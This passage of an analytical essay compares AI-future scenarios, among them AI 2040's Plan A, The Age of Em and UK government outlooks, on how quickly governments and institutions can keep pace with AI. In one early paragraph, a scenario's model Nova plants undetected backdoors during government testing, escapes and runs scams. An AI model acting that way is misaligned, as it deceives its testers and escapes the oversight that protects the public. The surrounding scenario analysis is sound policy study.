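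The longest delay is in reaching international agreement. In Diplomacy, countries start planning a global monitoring agency in early 2028. Some want a new body, while others want to expand the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to save time. After a year of debate, they sign a treaty in late 2031 and expand the IAEA because there is too little time left to build anything else. The delay is partly technical, because the technology for checking what happens inside a foreign data centre isn't ready, but the argument about which agency to use seems to be ordinary disagreement.

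The nine-month test in Diplomacy is harder to assess. Around New Year 2027, FrontierAI gives its model Nova to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body, which asks for more time because Nova might help somebody make a pathogen. The center approves a staged release in September, but Nova has already planted backdoors in the company's systems, and nobody finds them. After the release, a copy uses one to escape and makes about $140,000, mostly through scams, before the company and the US military's Cyber Command shut it down. The center had plenty of time but failed because it couldn't see what Nova had done. Within weeks of the escape, AI safety is at the top of diplomatic agendas.

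How the team built the scenarios helps explain why the speeds vary so much. The Centre for Future Generations began with nine main parameters, each of which could be true or false:

$$2^9 = 512 \text{ combinations.}$$

The team then discarded implausible combinations and grouped the rest. The parameter for automated research includes a speed, as it counts as true if AI can make research at least three times faster, but no parameter includes a speed for governments. A multilateral safety agreement, for example, counts as true whether it takes a month or ten years to negotiate. The writers therefore decided the pace of each parliament and ministry later, as they filled in the plot, and the method was not designed to vary it.

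Some of the quick reactions are also built into the premises. Diplomacy assumes from the start that a widely publicised incident turns scattered talks about safety into urgent international action. The companion essay makes the same general claim, that serious cooperation may become possible only after serious incidents. Because the scenario assumes that governments will respond urgently, it illustrates this claim but doesn't test it.

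These scenarios are not independent of *AI 2027*. The Centre for Future Generations team exchanged informal feedback with other scenario projects, including *AI 2027*, and drew on an earlier scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. In Take-off, researchers who propose a new idea in September 2027 often hear from the AI that it has already tested it. *AI 2027* has almost the same scene at OpenBrain. If both groups give Congress a small part, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached that view separately.

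### A government left out on purpose

In its scenarios, the Government Office for Science varies six uncertainties, such as how capable AI becomes and how many jobs it replaces, and scores each from 1 to 5. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows after 2028. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI matches an average person at most intellectual tasks. In Take-Off, AI beats experts at virtually all intellectual tasks from 2029.

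The British government introduces no new policy to deal with any of this, because the scenarios "do not account for any policy intervention from the UK government". Officials are supposed to add their own policies and see how well they work. The scenarios therefore don't specify how quickly the UK government acts. A scenario depicting a slow government would do so, for example by having it notice a problem in one year and pass a law two years later.

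When a scenario leaves out government action, readers can easily take this as a prediction that the government will be slow to act. In Transformation Economy, unemployment reaches the level of a recession, and only half of the people who lose their jobs to AI find new ones. There are large protests and AI becomes the decisive political issue, but the scenario describes no response from ministers. High energy prices and planning constraints leave the country short of data centres, so businesses rent computing power from the rest of Europe and profits go abroad. The scenario assumes that planning law stays as it is, and does not predict that the government will be too slow to reform it.

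The no-intervention rule doesn't apply to other governments. In Take-Off, the leading American companies have merged into a partnership with their government, and China has nationalised its AI sector. The US government gets each new system first. Its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes the UK, get limited access several months later, and the public waits several months more. Britain looks paralysed next to these two powers because of the rule, which is set out in the introductory chapters. Readers who turn straight to Take-Off will find only a couple of reminders of it, in the words "without intervention".

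The exclusion is also only partial. In Augmented Growth, the EU and the Five Eyes countries agree on safety standards for the most capable systems, so British officials must have helped negotiate them. Patients benefit from "transformed public services", which the government presumably approved and paid for.

When a government does little in a scenario, the scenario may be depicting a slow government or leaving out what the government does. An attempt that stalls is a sign of slowness. In Big AI, European governments try to build huge data centres but quarrel over the sites and wait for permits, which are causes of delay that a reader can check. In the UK scenarios, nobody in London proposes a measure that then gets stuck, which suggests an omission.

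The staged access in Take-Off could still affect the tempo of government, because British officials would be using AI several months older than the AI in Washington. If AI advice speeds up government, they would get that benefit later because of their delayed access, independently of Parliament's timetable.

In the Transformation Economy scenario, people still sign off on major strategic decisions but overrule AI less and less. In Take-Off, they almost always approve recommendations that they struggle to understand. Both scenarios still require human approval, but it probably takes very little time because people don't use it to think the decision through. A rule that a person must approve a decision is therefore little guide to how long the decision takes.

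The Government Office for Science supports its assumptions about AI with measurements. The length of software tasks that leading models complete about half the time rose from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. It gives no comparable figure for how long a British bill or an American executive order takes. For the UK, this is by design, because the user supplies the policy and its timing. A department that expects a bill to take eighteen months could start it in January 2029, when Take-Off's AI overtakes experts, and see it become law in mid-2030. For the other governments, the writers had to choose a pace and gave no reasons for their choice.

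### The view from a bad 2030

*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* is the only one of these texts that ranks the branches of the US government by speed. In its scenario, the legislature and the courts "have been much slower than the executive in adapting to AI" and might not be able to restrain an executive that "moves at AI speed". The essay gives no figures for this and doesn't directly explain why the other two branches are behind.

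The author wants bodies that oversee government to have access to strong AI models, and complains that many people in government, universities and the media have little idea what AI can already do. This suggests that Congress is slow because it lacks the tools and the knowledge, and that it could catch up fairly soon after getting them. *AI 2027* implies a less hopeful view, since its Congress stays slow even after getting powerful AI. Neither text has much evidence on whether access to AI would speed Congress up, which matters a lot for whether a slow legislature in 2030 is believable.

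The essay better explains why the same government can act quickly on one problem and slowly on another. Governments reacted quickly to COVID-19 with stay-at-home orders but have been slow to act on climate change. Their constitutions didn't change, so the kind of problem must explain much of the difference. The author fears that AI may resemble climate change, as a risk that is spread out, politically disputed, and gradual at first and then sudden. If so, a pause in AI development might not give society useful time to adapt, because governments that feel no urgency could waste the extra years.

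In the outline of a hot mess, however, speed does as much harm as delay. People blame AI for job losses, the mood turns against it, and data centre construction slows. Companies reserve their scarce computing power for the customers who pay most. A terrorist group then uses AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack, and the US government panics and quickly bars all new models from general release. The outline doesn't mention Congress. The ban makes everything after it more dangerous. Only the laboratories and the security services now have the best AI, China starts a secret programme of its own, and eventually one side thinks it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first.

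### Short stories and long ones

A scenario that covers two years can reasonably leave most institutions unchanged, because few countries rewrite a constitution or rebuild an agency in that time. Over fifteen years, the United States holds at least three presidential elections, and officials who grew up with AI replace some of those who didn't. If an institution is still slow at the end of a fifteen-year scenario, the writer needs a better explanation than for slowness at the beginning.

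These scenarios allow only a rough comparison. Most of the important decisions in *AI 2027* fall within about two years. Three of the scenarios by Özcan and colleagues end in 2029 and two end in 2032. The British outlooks reach 2040 but are only a few paragraphs long.

Institutions do change more in the longer scenarios. In Diplomacy, the American and Chinese leaders set up a hotline after Nova's escape. When another company asks in February 2029 for a ban on more powerful models, the leaders use the hotline and agree within weeks or a few months to limit public release. In Take-off, AI runs whole organisations by 2030, and people who overruled it a year earlier have learned that it is usually right. In one of that scenario's endings, AI systems consult people regularly by 2032, and progress slows because humanity has chosen to reflect on what it wants before going further.

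The British scenarios are similar. In Augmented Growth, social and legal constraints keep people involved in most work in 2030, but the Government Office for Science warns that these constraints may later stop applying to more and more occupations. In Slow Burn, slow progress may leave organisations better prepared for a later breakthrough, or they may still be unprepared when it comes.

The number of years does not explain all of this. Arms Race lasts only four years, and by its end both armies have automated most of their command structures because each fears the other's speed. The longer stories also tend to contain more powerful AI and more crises, either of which could change an institution quickly. With so few cases, nobody can separate these causes.

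The longer scenarios leave some decisions slow without explaining why. In July 2031 in the other ending of Diplomacy, FrontierAI can run tens of thousands of AI researchers at about 50 times human speed, and its chief executive asks the President to let the company deploy them widely. The President decides "after weeks of consultation". If that means three weeks, each AI could have done as much thinking in that time as a human does in almost three years.

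Özcan and colleagues don't say whether the White House uses AI to prepare its decision. The White House settles on a twelve-month trial, which is 50 subjective years, and China copies the move within days. China's speed may reflect a belief that autocracies decide faster, or only that copying a decision is easier than making one. The President is "newly inaugurated", although no regular inauguration falls between January 2029 and January 2033. The story doesn't mention a president dying or resigning, so Özcan and colleagues probably weren't tracking the government's calendar closely.

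The licensing treaty of late 2031 is a stranger case, because its members design it from scratch when very capable AI already exists. Once a year, they review the limit on how powerful a model may be, and they can raise it only with a supermajority. The supermajority is clearly meant to make the safety limit hard to loosen, but the yearly interval has no stated purpose. People in the story expect about a decade of scientific progress in a few years. If that means three years, each annual review would have to deal with more than three years of progress at the old pace.

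## Scenarios that slow AI to a pace governments can follow

A scenario can also narrow the tempo gap by slowing the AI. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published on 9 July 2026, superintelligence is on course for 2030, but the American and Chinese governments agree to delay it, and it arrives in 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction, but calls it "plausible enough to aim for". Thomas Larsen led the project, and Kokotajlo and Lifland are among the five co-authors.

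Scott Alexander, who also contributed, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the scenario gives America extra foresight and has it make only good choices, while other countries behave as they really would, which includes cheating when that benefits them. The American government's speed is therefore part of the recommendation, while the Chinese government's speed is a prediction. The story's dates don't show how fast Washington would really move.

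### From the 2028 election to 2040

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarises the story's yearly chapters. In 2027, Congress passes an AI Transparency Act that changes little. By 2028, the data centres under construction cost twice the US military budget, and AI is the main issue in the presidential election. Kokotajlo said on a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare that the story leaves open who wins. The winner carries out the plan they campaigned on.

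In 2029 the president declares that "this mad race toward superintelligence must end" and proposes an agreement to China, which accepts. China's leaders have their own worries about lost jobs, unrest and AI that nobody controls. They are also losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit them, as Alexander points out.

The owners of large data centres and their suppliers then declare their big purchases and sales, starting with companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, a unit based on one of Nvidia's AI chips. Within a year, every company with more than 0.001 per cent of the world's AI computing power has accounted for its holdings. Hamamoto gives that threshold as about 2,800 H100-equivalents, which implies a world total of about 280 million. Inspectors visit the other side's data centres, and by the end of the year each government is confident that the other is hiding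 no more than about 1 per cent (1 per cent of the world total would be 2.8 million H100-equivalents).

Meanwhile, all new training stops. Companies may keep running their existing models, and each side installs devices in the other's data centres to detect any new training. By the end of 2029, most of the world has joined the agreement, whose members now call themselves the Consortium.

Training resumes in 2030 under shared rules. Companies must publish nearly everything about how they train their models, so that rivals and outside auditors can raise the alarm, but customers' use of AI stays private. Alexander describes the two countries raising the limit on AI capability at the same rate. They try to get most of the improvement from extra computing power, because they can switch off a data centre but can't recall a better algorithm once it has spread.

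By 2032, AI and robots are replacing workers so quickly that the United States starts a citizen's dividend, funded by the fees companies pay for permits to run computing power and robots. Hamamoto puts the dividend at $45,000 per adult in 2032 and about $1 million by 2035, in 2025 dollars. In Alexander's launch-day account, it starts at $25,000 in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035. The scenario has been revised several times since July, and its authors say they are uncertain about its economics.

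In 2035, AI equals the best human experts in every field, and the Consortium stops making it more capable. Vast numbers of copies then work on alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match what people intend. Around 2040, once regulators trust the result, governments hand AI what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer". The American president and the Chinese leader still make day-to-day policy, but an AI controls the nuclear missiles and would refuse to launch them for anyone attempting a coup. Work towards superintelligence then resumes.

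### Making the AI wait

Plan A reverses the inequality from *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* by spacing out the changes in AI until people have time to respond to each one:

$$\tau_{\rm AI} \geq \tau_{\rm response}.$$

Regulators raise the limit on AI only when they are confident that the next step is safe. If a safety review takes twice as long as planned, any increase is delayed until the review is finished.

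In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Kokotajlo explains why he treats human deliberation as nearly fixed. Asked whether people could keep up with the changes of the 2030s, he answers that AIs thinking at 100 times human speed would not bring centuries of social progress in a year, because people would still think at their old speed. If everybody had such an AI to talk to, he says, the pace would probably end up somewhere in between. Like Forethought's version, his argument applies to presidents and treaty negotiators as much as to voters.

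The table compares Plan A with several other courses the United States could take in 2029. The lengths of time are Lifland's median estimates, and the odds show the range of estimates from five of the authors. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers.

| Plan | What happens from 2029 | Time from automated coding to AI that could take over | Authors' odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
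| A | Verified slowdown agreed with China | About 6 years | 3–15% |
| B | The US sabotages China's AI projects to gain time | About 2 to 3 years | 8–15% |
| C+ | The US slows its own companies by regulation | About 1.5 years | 8–25% |
| C | The leading company spends some of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 10–20% |
| D | Companies race at almost full speed | About 1 year | 25–50% |

Any six-year period includes three House elections and at least one presidential election, so under Plan A voters could remove a government that was handling the transition badly. A single year may include neither, so under Plan D the whole transition could fit between two elections.

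Even so, life in Plan A is not slow. The American economy grows by about 50 per cent in 2032, against a usual 3 per cent, and

$$1.03^{14} \approx 1.5,$$

so a Congress that passed one budget a year would face some 14 years of ordinary growth between budgets. The plan gives regulators time to check the AI, but it leaves a very large tempo gap in taxation, housing and employment. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, whom Hamamoto cites, doubts that any realistic scenario has 50 per cent growth in one year. If that is right, the rest of government would have an easier time than the authors expect.

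The governments can't deliberate for as long as they like, either. Alexander wants the main work done within a decade or two, partly because treaties break down. The team calculates that if China hid 1.5 per cent of its computing power, a secret project using it could reach an intelligence explosion in somewhat more than ten years. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, and once a university-sized computer can train dangerous AI, inspectors are unlikely to find every one. Yet according to 80,000 Hours, Plan A would allow the pause of 2035 to continue indefinitely if alignment were still unsolved. An indefinite pause isn't possible if agreements are as fragile as Alexander fears.

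Durability also leads the authors to prefer Plan A to Plan S, a worldwide halt to developing more capable AI. They expect a halt to collapse within a decade or so, with less safety research done by then. They have some sympathy for Plan S, though, and concede that inexpert regulators would find it harder to botch because it is simpler. One reason may be that it requires fewer decisions, since regulators would have to enforce the halt but not repeatedly judge how far to raise a limit.

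AI does speed up one kind of human decision in Plan A. Voters, politicians and journalists consult AI forecasters they have come to trust, which can show convincingly where a policy would lead. Alexander calls this Plan A's "excuse" for the political will behind the reforms of the 2030s and writes that it "breathes new life into our usually sclerotic political system". In *AI 2027*, by contrast, members of Congress get a superhuman adviser and legislate no faster. Trusted forecasts could plausibly shorten arguments about what a dividend would do to prices, but they would help less with arguments about who deserves the money. In Plan A, for example, people outside the United States receive an average dividend of $1,200 in the year when Americans get $45,000. Plan A treats this gap as an unfair concession to political reality.

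### Testing a policy by telling its story

The authors chose a story because of a method they call scenario scrutiny. Someone proposing a policy tries to write a detailed, plausible story in which it succeeds, and looks for the point where the story stops being believable. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that many ambitious plans fail this test, or at least turn out to have problems their supporters had missed. He thinks people without a plan should try it too, because muddling through may lead to something like the events of *AI 2027*.

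The method exposed a timing problem in the team's plan. They wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before AI could replace the best human programmers. Then they realised that a robust agreement would need verification technology, much of which didn't exist, so they added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it. A conventional policy paper could have recommended both the pause and the technology without anyone noticing how far ahead of the pause that work had to start.

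Scenario scrutiny is less good at testing what the author has assumed. Richard Ngo, who helped to critique drafts of the plan, complains that readers can't easily tell which events are aims and which are there for realism. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), reports that many readers had the same trouble, and that Larsen answered by pointing to a supplement that separates the two. The supplement should help careful readers, but if the story assumes that America makes good choices, extra detail about their consequences can't show that America could make them in time.

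A mostly favourable review on the forum LessWrong, *Plan A by AI 2040*, predicts that the story will err as most science fiction does, by describing a world that is easier to understand and relate to than the real one will be. The story's political offices may be an example. Kokotajlo expects the political factions of 2037 to have been "totally destroyed and rebuilt", yet in 2040 a president and a paramount leader still run everyday policy. The authors want people to stay in charge of policy, which explains why humans hold power but not why they hold it through the same offices as in 2026.

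### Washington as a single executive

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Dave Friedman objects that the government in AI 2040 moves too fast, whereas most complaints about government in AI scenarios are that it moves too slowly. In the scenario, an alarmed president picks a strategy and then quickly compels the laboratories, reorganises the country's data centres, negotiates inspections and commits the United States for a decade. Friedman argues that an election mandate does not give a president the administrative machinery to do this. He points out that private companies own the data centres, Congress controls the money, courts hear claims about property, states influence energy and construction, and the Senate has to consent to formal treaties.

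Friedman argues that a government's capacity is specific to certain tasks, so fear doesn't make the government more capable in general. In Plan A, however, China and the United States each suddenly acquire the other's strengths. China is good at directing firms and building infrastructure but bad at independent audits. The United States has stronger courts and more private expertise but can't direct companies as quickly.

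The schedule for checking chips is the most concrete part of the objection. The plan requires declarations and new equipment covering about 99 per cent of the world's AI computing power. According to Friedman, the project acknowledges in its own assessment that many of the necessary systems don't exist and that core work on them has not started or is behind schedule. Yet the scenario moves from immature prototypes to accounting for nearly all of that computing power in about three years.

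Alexander thinks the monitoring technology would take one or two years to develop, so it could be ready within three if work starts promptly. The 2029 rules are also deliberately crude, because checking that nobody is training anything is easier than checking that everybody is training safely. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the first deal as a "crude stopgap" that a better regime later replaces. These points make the engineering look feasible on a tight schedule, but they don't address the obstacle in the Senate.

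Alexander cites New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, as evidence of how long agreements last, but it also shows how long they take to make. Talks began in the spring of 2009 and the treaty came into force in February 2011, even though the two countries had already been inspecting each other's weapons for about two decades. In Plan A, countries complete a harder negotiation, carry out the first inspections and get most of the world to join, all within one year. In the Centre for Future Generations' Diplomacy scenario, a comparable treaty takes almost four years.

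A president could save time by avoiding a treaty vote, but an agreement made that way would probably be easier to undo. The nuclear deal with Iran, another of Alexander's precedents, didn't need a vote, and the next president abandoned it in 2018. A president who takes office in January 2029 has to leave by January 2037, so at least one successor must keep to Plan A before 2040.

Other critics think the politics would go differently. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement asks why no candidate in 2028 proposes that the government take over the AI companies, since many voters dislike them and the Defense Production Act already offers some authority to do it. The president in *AI 2027* goes partway by merging rival companies into OpenBrain. A full takeover would be quicker than Plan A and might well be more popular.

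Friedman also worries about how the plan guards against a breakdown. Kokotajlo says that if the agreement collapsed after several years, the race would resume with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power, and so would go faster than if nobody had paused. To prevent this, under the plan China builds its new data centres in Canada and America builds its own in Mongolia, where the owner can't easily defend them and would destroy them before letting a rival take control. Friedman replies that valuable and exposed buildings tempt governments to strike first, or to destroy them in a false alarm. Leaders could therefore have very little time in a crisis, even though the agreement was supposed to give them more.

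Friedman would start with smaller steps, such as crisis hotlines, limited inspections and domestic laws that could survive a change of leadership, and would treat Plan A as a possible but distant endpoint.

### What the authors concede

The authors defend Plan A largely by saying that they don't expect it to happen. All five who gave odds think the race in Plan D is most likely, with estimates ranging from Lifland's 25 per cent to Larsen's 50. They give Plan A 3 to 15 per cent. 80,000 Hours reports 5 to 20 per cent, but for Plan A "or something like it", which may account for the difference. Friedman cites another estimate from their analysis, a roughly 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously weakened within ten years. If the agreement were made in 2029, those ten years would end in 2039, a year before the handover.

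These odds are an answer to the charge of naivety about whether governments will adopt the plan, but not to Friedman's point that a test of a policy can't simply stipulate the political change the policy depends on. Mowshowitz offers a better reply, that politics often looks hopeless until circumstances change. In January 2020, hardly anyone expected lockdowns and trillions of dollars in payments. But a government could order those measures on its own, while inspections by a rival power also need the rival's agreement.

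Kokotajlo has since changed part of the plan, telling Lawfare in August that one possible regret was having almost nothing important happen before the deal with China, and that serious regulation at home now seems easier to achieve and more likely to bring China along. The project's proposals of 5 August therefore put domestic rules first. One would let companies automate their research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier, giving outsiders nine months to study a model before it could speed up work on its successors. Another would reserve perhaps 70 per cent of computing power for serving customers. These proposals partly meet Friedman's objection because Congress or an agency could adopt them without waiting for a treaty, though the group admits that they are less polished than *AI 2040*.

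### Preparing to slow down later

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (2026), by the American think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), assesses their case and puts the number of signatories at over 1,300. It divides the argument into three steps: the companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be dangerous, and a good response is to build the option to "pace" it. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed the letter. He found this very encouraging because until recently the companies had said they would race.

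An option to slow down is a smaller request than Plan A, and it directly concerns how fast governments can act. A government that already has legal authority, trained staff and working monitors can act soon after it notices a problem, but creating them first may take years, even if its leaders decide quickly.

IFP accepts only part of the employees' argument. It finds evidence of rapid progress towards automated research, but thinks it is much less clear how far this would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. It still recommends some preparation, partly because disruption from AI could provoke a political backlash in which governments, as in the hot mess, act too quickly and pass badly reasoned laws, such as broad bans on new data centres.

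*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, an article on the blog Noahpinion, sets three conditions for its recommendations. Each must have small downsides or clear benefits even if automated research never arrives, must not put cautious laboratories or countries at a disadvantage, and must not create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse. The recommendations include giving government a better view of automated research and developing verification technology. IFP also wants American officials to use their existing AI talks with China to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify compliance. This is close to the gradual approach Friedman prefers, and it would start the slow technical work before any president needed the results.

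Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggests preparing the political decision too. People who disagree about AI could settle on warning signs now, such as unemployment above 25 per cent, and agree to take a slowdown much more seriously if enough of those signs appeared by a certain date. They would then have most of the argument before the crisis began. Mowshowitz likes the idea in theory but doubts that anyone could make such an agreement hold, because people have already rushed past many things they once considered obvious red lines.

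## Scenarios in which firms and governments run at machine speed

A few writers have imagined speeding institutions up instead of slowing AI down. *The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Robin Hanson, is the most thorough attempt. It describes a society of brain emulations, or "ems", which are software copies of scanned human brains. An em has the skills and habits of the person it came from, but its owner can copy it, and it thinks faster on a faster computer. Ems take over most jobs, including management and government, so the decision-makers speed up along with everybody else.

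### Thinking speed as an expense

The typical em is a "kilo-em", which thinks 1,000 times faster than a person:

1 day × 1,000 = 1,000 subjective days, or about 2.7 years.

The cost of running an em rises roughly in proportion to its speed. An organisation can therefore pay more to decide faster, so its decision tempo depends partly on its budget.

Hanson settles on this speed because a much slower em would see its job change before its career was over, as the economy doubles every few weeks. A much faster em would have trouble meeting colleagues across the city.

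In Hanson's scenario, managers run faster than the ems they manage. Speeds cluster at levels about eight times apart, so a manager one level up has eight hours to think for every hour workers spend on a task. In that time the manager can read what several teams have done, notice where their plans conflict and decide what each should do next, which lets one manager coordinate more workers. Not all ems run this fast because it costs eight times as much, and slower ems can do fewer tasks but do them better.

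Distance limits how far a fast organisation can spread. Ems meet in virtual reality, which works well only if signals arrive sooner than the participants can react. Hanson calculates that kilo-ems need to be within 15 km of each other. At the speed of light, a signal takes

$$\frac{2 \times 15\ \text{km}}{300{,}000\ \text{km/s}} = 0.0001\ \text{s}$$

to go there and back, which feels like a tenth of a second to a kilo-em. By the same rule, minds at 50 times human speed, like the AIs of September 2027 in *AI 2027*, could hold a meeting from 300 km apart. Minds at 8,000 times human speed would have to be within 2 km.

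This limits conversation but doesn't stop an organisation from working over longer distances. A kilo-em in Washington would wait about 26 subjective seconds for each reply from San Francisco, which is frustrating in a meeting but very quick for a letter. A firm could probably still cover a continent if its branches wrote to each other and settled more questions on their own. Moving objects is harder because a one-hour delivery feels like six weeks to a kilo-em, so ems make most things near where they need them.

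### How ems govern themselves

In Hanson's scenario, em firms are larger and better managed than today's, and they put more effort into coordination. Cities replace some committees with markets. A city can allocate land, power and cooling through a combinatorial auction, in which bidders state what they would pay for a whole package, such as a site and the pipes to cool it. One round of the auction can settle allocations that a planning office might need many meetings to work out.

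In decision markets, speculators bet on what would happen if a city adopted a policy and what would happen if it didn't, and the city's rulers compare the prices. Hanson thinks some cities might commit to following these markets, which would leave their rulers little to deliberate about except what policy should achieve.

Strong central rulers also become more practical, because a ruler can run faster than everyone else and fill sensitive posts with short-lived copies of the same mind. Ems can also argue about secrets without revealing them. A ruler and a sceptic each put a copy into a sealed "safe", where the ruler's copy explains the secret, and the safe outputs only a yes or no. In *AI 2027*, secrecy keeps Congress uninformed until October 2027. A safe would remove that cause of delay, but only for legislators who can copy themselves.

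Voting is harder to adapt to ems. Hanson thinks that one vote per em would work badly, presumably because candidates could copy their supporters. Weighting votes by speed seems feasible, but somebody would have to monitor closely how fast each em runs. Shifting coalitions of clans, each made up of all the copies of one person, may also dominate politics and make change difficult. Ems would still have to argue over political decisions, though they could do so 1,000 times faster than humans.

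Ordinary people live comfortably on the margins, and their lives change little. If the economy doubled once a month, a human legislature that passed one budget a year would find it

$$2^{12} = 4{,}096$$

times larger each time. From the pattern of earlier eras, Hanson roughly estimates that the whole age of em would last a year or two, which is less than one American presidential term. The scenario has a good reason to ignore human parliaments, since they could hardly do anything before it ended.

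In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, the economist Bryan Caplan counters that biological humans will keep control of politics and business if AIs are psychologically like robots. Ems are copies of people, so some of them presumably want power, but obedient software might do all the work and leave the top positions to humans. Decisions at the top would then again happen at human speed.

Anders Sandberg's *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* explains that Hanson assumes things behave as they have in the past, or as mainstream theory predicts, unless another part of the scenario gives a compelling reason for them not to. Hanson mostly treats institutions this way. This is also a default, but he states it openly, so readers can object to it. He puts the chance of this exact future at much less than one in a thousand. One of his simplifying assumptions, that markets are competitive and regulation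 is light, deserves particular suspicion here because it excludes many of the bodies that make decisions slowly.

### A company of copied managers

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applies some of the same ideas to AI that doesn't come from a human brain. In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), he uses Google as an example and imagines an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

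Sundar Pichai can't personally oversee Google's 200,000 employees, but copies of an AI Pichai could replace all 30,000 middle managers, plan every product and check every proposed change to the company's software. The firm would no longer have to recruit and train managers. The copies also wouldn't have to send questions up the hierarchy, because each would already have the chief executive's judgement.

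A central AI, which Patel calls "mega-Sundar", then learns from everything the copies see. Pichai gets reports and dashboards that other people have filtered, whereas the copies can pass on what they know directly, as the AI's internal representations. This saves the time employees spend writing, summarising and reading reports. Merging knowledge probably also helps the firm notice problems sooner.

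Google could also give the central AI, Mega-Sundar, far more time to think. Patel suggests that spending $100 billion a year on computing might be worthwhile because it would buy millions of subjective hours of planning. Today, a decision may wait for weeks because the only person who can make it is busy, whereas Mega-Sundar would be too busy only if it ran out of computing power.

Some delays remain, including one in Patel's example. Mega-Sundar asks how the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the agencies that review American mergers, would respond if Google bought eBay. It simulates three years of the market and uses its last five minutes of computing time to compare 1,000 other strategies. But the real FTC would still have to respond, and Patel doesn't describe any change in how fast it works. American law usually makes companies wait 30 days after they notify the government of a large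 merger, which is about four subjective years at 50 times human speed.

Customers also take time to respond. Patel borrows the writer Gwern Branwen's argument that a firm's internal plans need an outside test, which profits and losses provide in a market economy. This test is slower than planning, and a firm that ignores it for too long may become very efficient at making things nobody wants.

Patel leaves the board's role open. The board might make all the decisions with the help of $10 billion of computing, or departments might compete for money and computing power. Shareholders would still own the company and have the right to make decisions, but it isn't clear how they would use that right. They would know as little as they do now, while the company's AI managers would know everything.

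The essay describes a finished company but gives no dates or steps for getting there. Patel is only 25 per cent sure that the description is roughly right. The essay also assumes that the copies share the firm's goals. If they share one manager's judgement, they presumably share that manager's mistakes, and the company could make the same error in every department before anyone noticed.

### Human boards in 2041

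*Looking back from 2041*, a short fictional history on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how companies might come to automate their work. It is meant as one possible future, not a prediction. In the late 2020s, companies start recording exactly what they want from each task and rearranging work so that software can do it. People check the automated processes for errors until software can do most of the checking too.

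The first companies without human workers appear in 2032. They are mostly gimmicks, with human boards that act rather like managers, and they don't do very well. Automated management spreads over the next few years, and many companies that are slow to adopt it go out of business because they can't match their rivals' prices.

In one scenario, the law in 2041 still requires human directors everywhere except in two small countries, but directors increasingly let AI do much or all of their work. As in the British government's scenarios, the required human step remains but no longer takes much human time.

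In the scenario, most regulators adopt new technology much more slowly than the firms they oversee, because people resist handing lawmaking to machines and companies lobby hard, probably with automated campaigns. Estonia is an exception. It experiments with automated regulators that can inspect firms more thoroughly, which in principle makes up for the lack of human oversight inside those firms.

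The story suggests a third cause, which is that a slow company loses customers to faster ones, while a slow regulator has no rival to take over from it. Even so, the story's human regulators break up monopolies more readily than before, because splitting an automated company usually wastes less.

All this happens slowly compared with *AI 2027*. Technological progress in the early 2030s is only 1.5 to 2 times faster than a decade earlier, so firms have years to experiment. One reader comments that if AI speeds up its own development enough, this way of running companies might become outdated almost as soon as it becomes popular.

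### Agencies staffed by AI

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) considers what a government could do with AI that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults. Its example is a policy analyst's job. One AI reads the licensing rules while a second checks the case law and a third contacts outsiders for missing data. Another step combines the results into a recommendation, and a human official then approves or rejects it, which accounts for nearly all the time the job still takes.

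They describe two kinds of automated agency. One is a single large system that copies itself as work comes in and sends information wherever it needs it, at "an inhuman speed". The other keeps the ranks, files and written rules of the bureaucracy that the sociologist Max Weber described a century ago, but staffs it with AI. If the second design worked, it would mean that hierarchy and paperwork are slow largely because people carry them out.

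Regulation could also adjust in real time without constant human attention. Bullock and colleagues see a danger in faster enforcement, which they illustrate with Tesla's 2022 recall of driving software that rolled through stop signs at empty junctions. Human drivers often do the same, and the police usually let them. A machine can enforce such a law perfectly within a day of being switched on, but only a legislature can rewrite it. If only the agencies sped up, a slow legislature would therefore do more harm.

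Bullock and colleagues discuss "digital twins", AI models of individual citizens that could vote on their behalf. An AI system could propose laws, poll the twins and revise the proposals, perhaps many times before a human parliament had met. They suggest that a twin that was right 99 per cent of the time might be a reasonable proxy for someone too busy to take part. Such a twin would still misrepresent its citizen about ten times in 1,000 votes, a number a fast legislature might reach quickly. Elected representatives might end up supervising the system more than representing people, and citizens might lose a meaningful part in their own government.

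Bullock and colleagues explain why agencies may be slow to change even when the AI is good. Officials need tools that fit their work, old computer systems are hard to replace, and the public has to trust the results. In one field study they cite, a model correctly identified fraudulent firms and inspectors confirmed that the firms didn't exist, but the tax department was still slow and inconsistent about acting. It had no clear procedure for handling the warnings, and better AI would not have found the fraud sooner or closed that gap.

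People may also want a human to decide. The economists Anton Korinek and Megan Juelfs call jobs that survive for this reason "nostalgic". Bullock and colleagues expect the preference to matter most where decisions carry moral weight. They recommend combining AI with human judgement, but don't estimate how much this would slow decisions.

### A court hearing in five minutes

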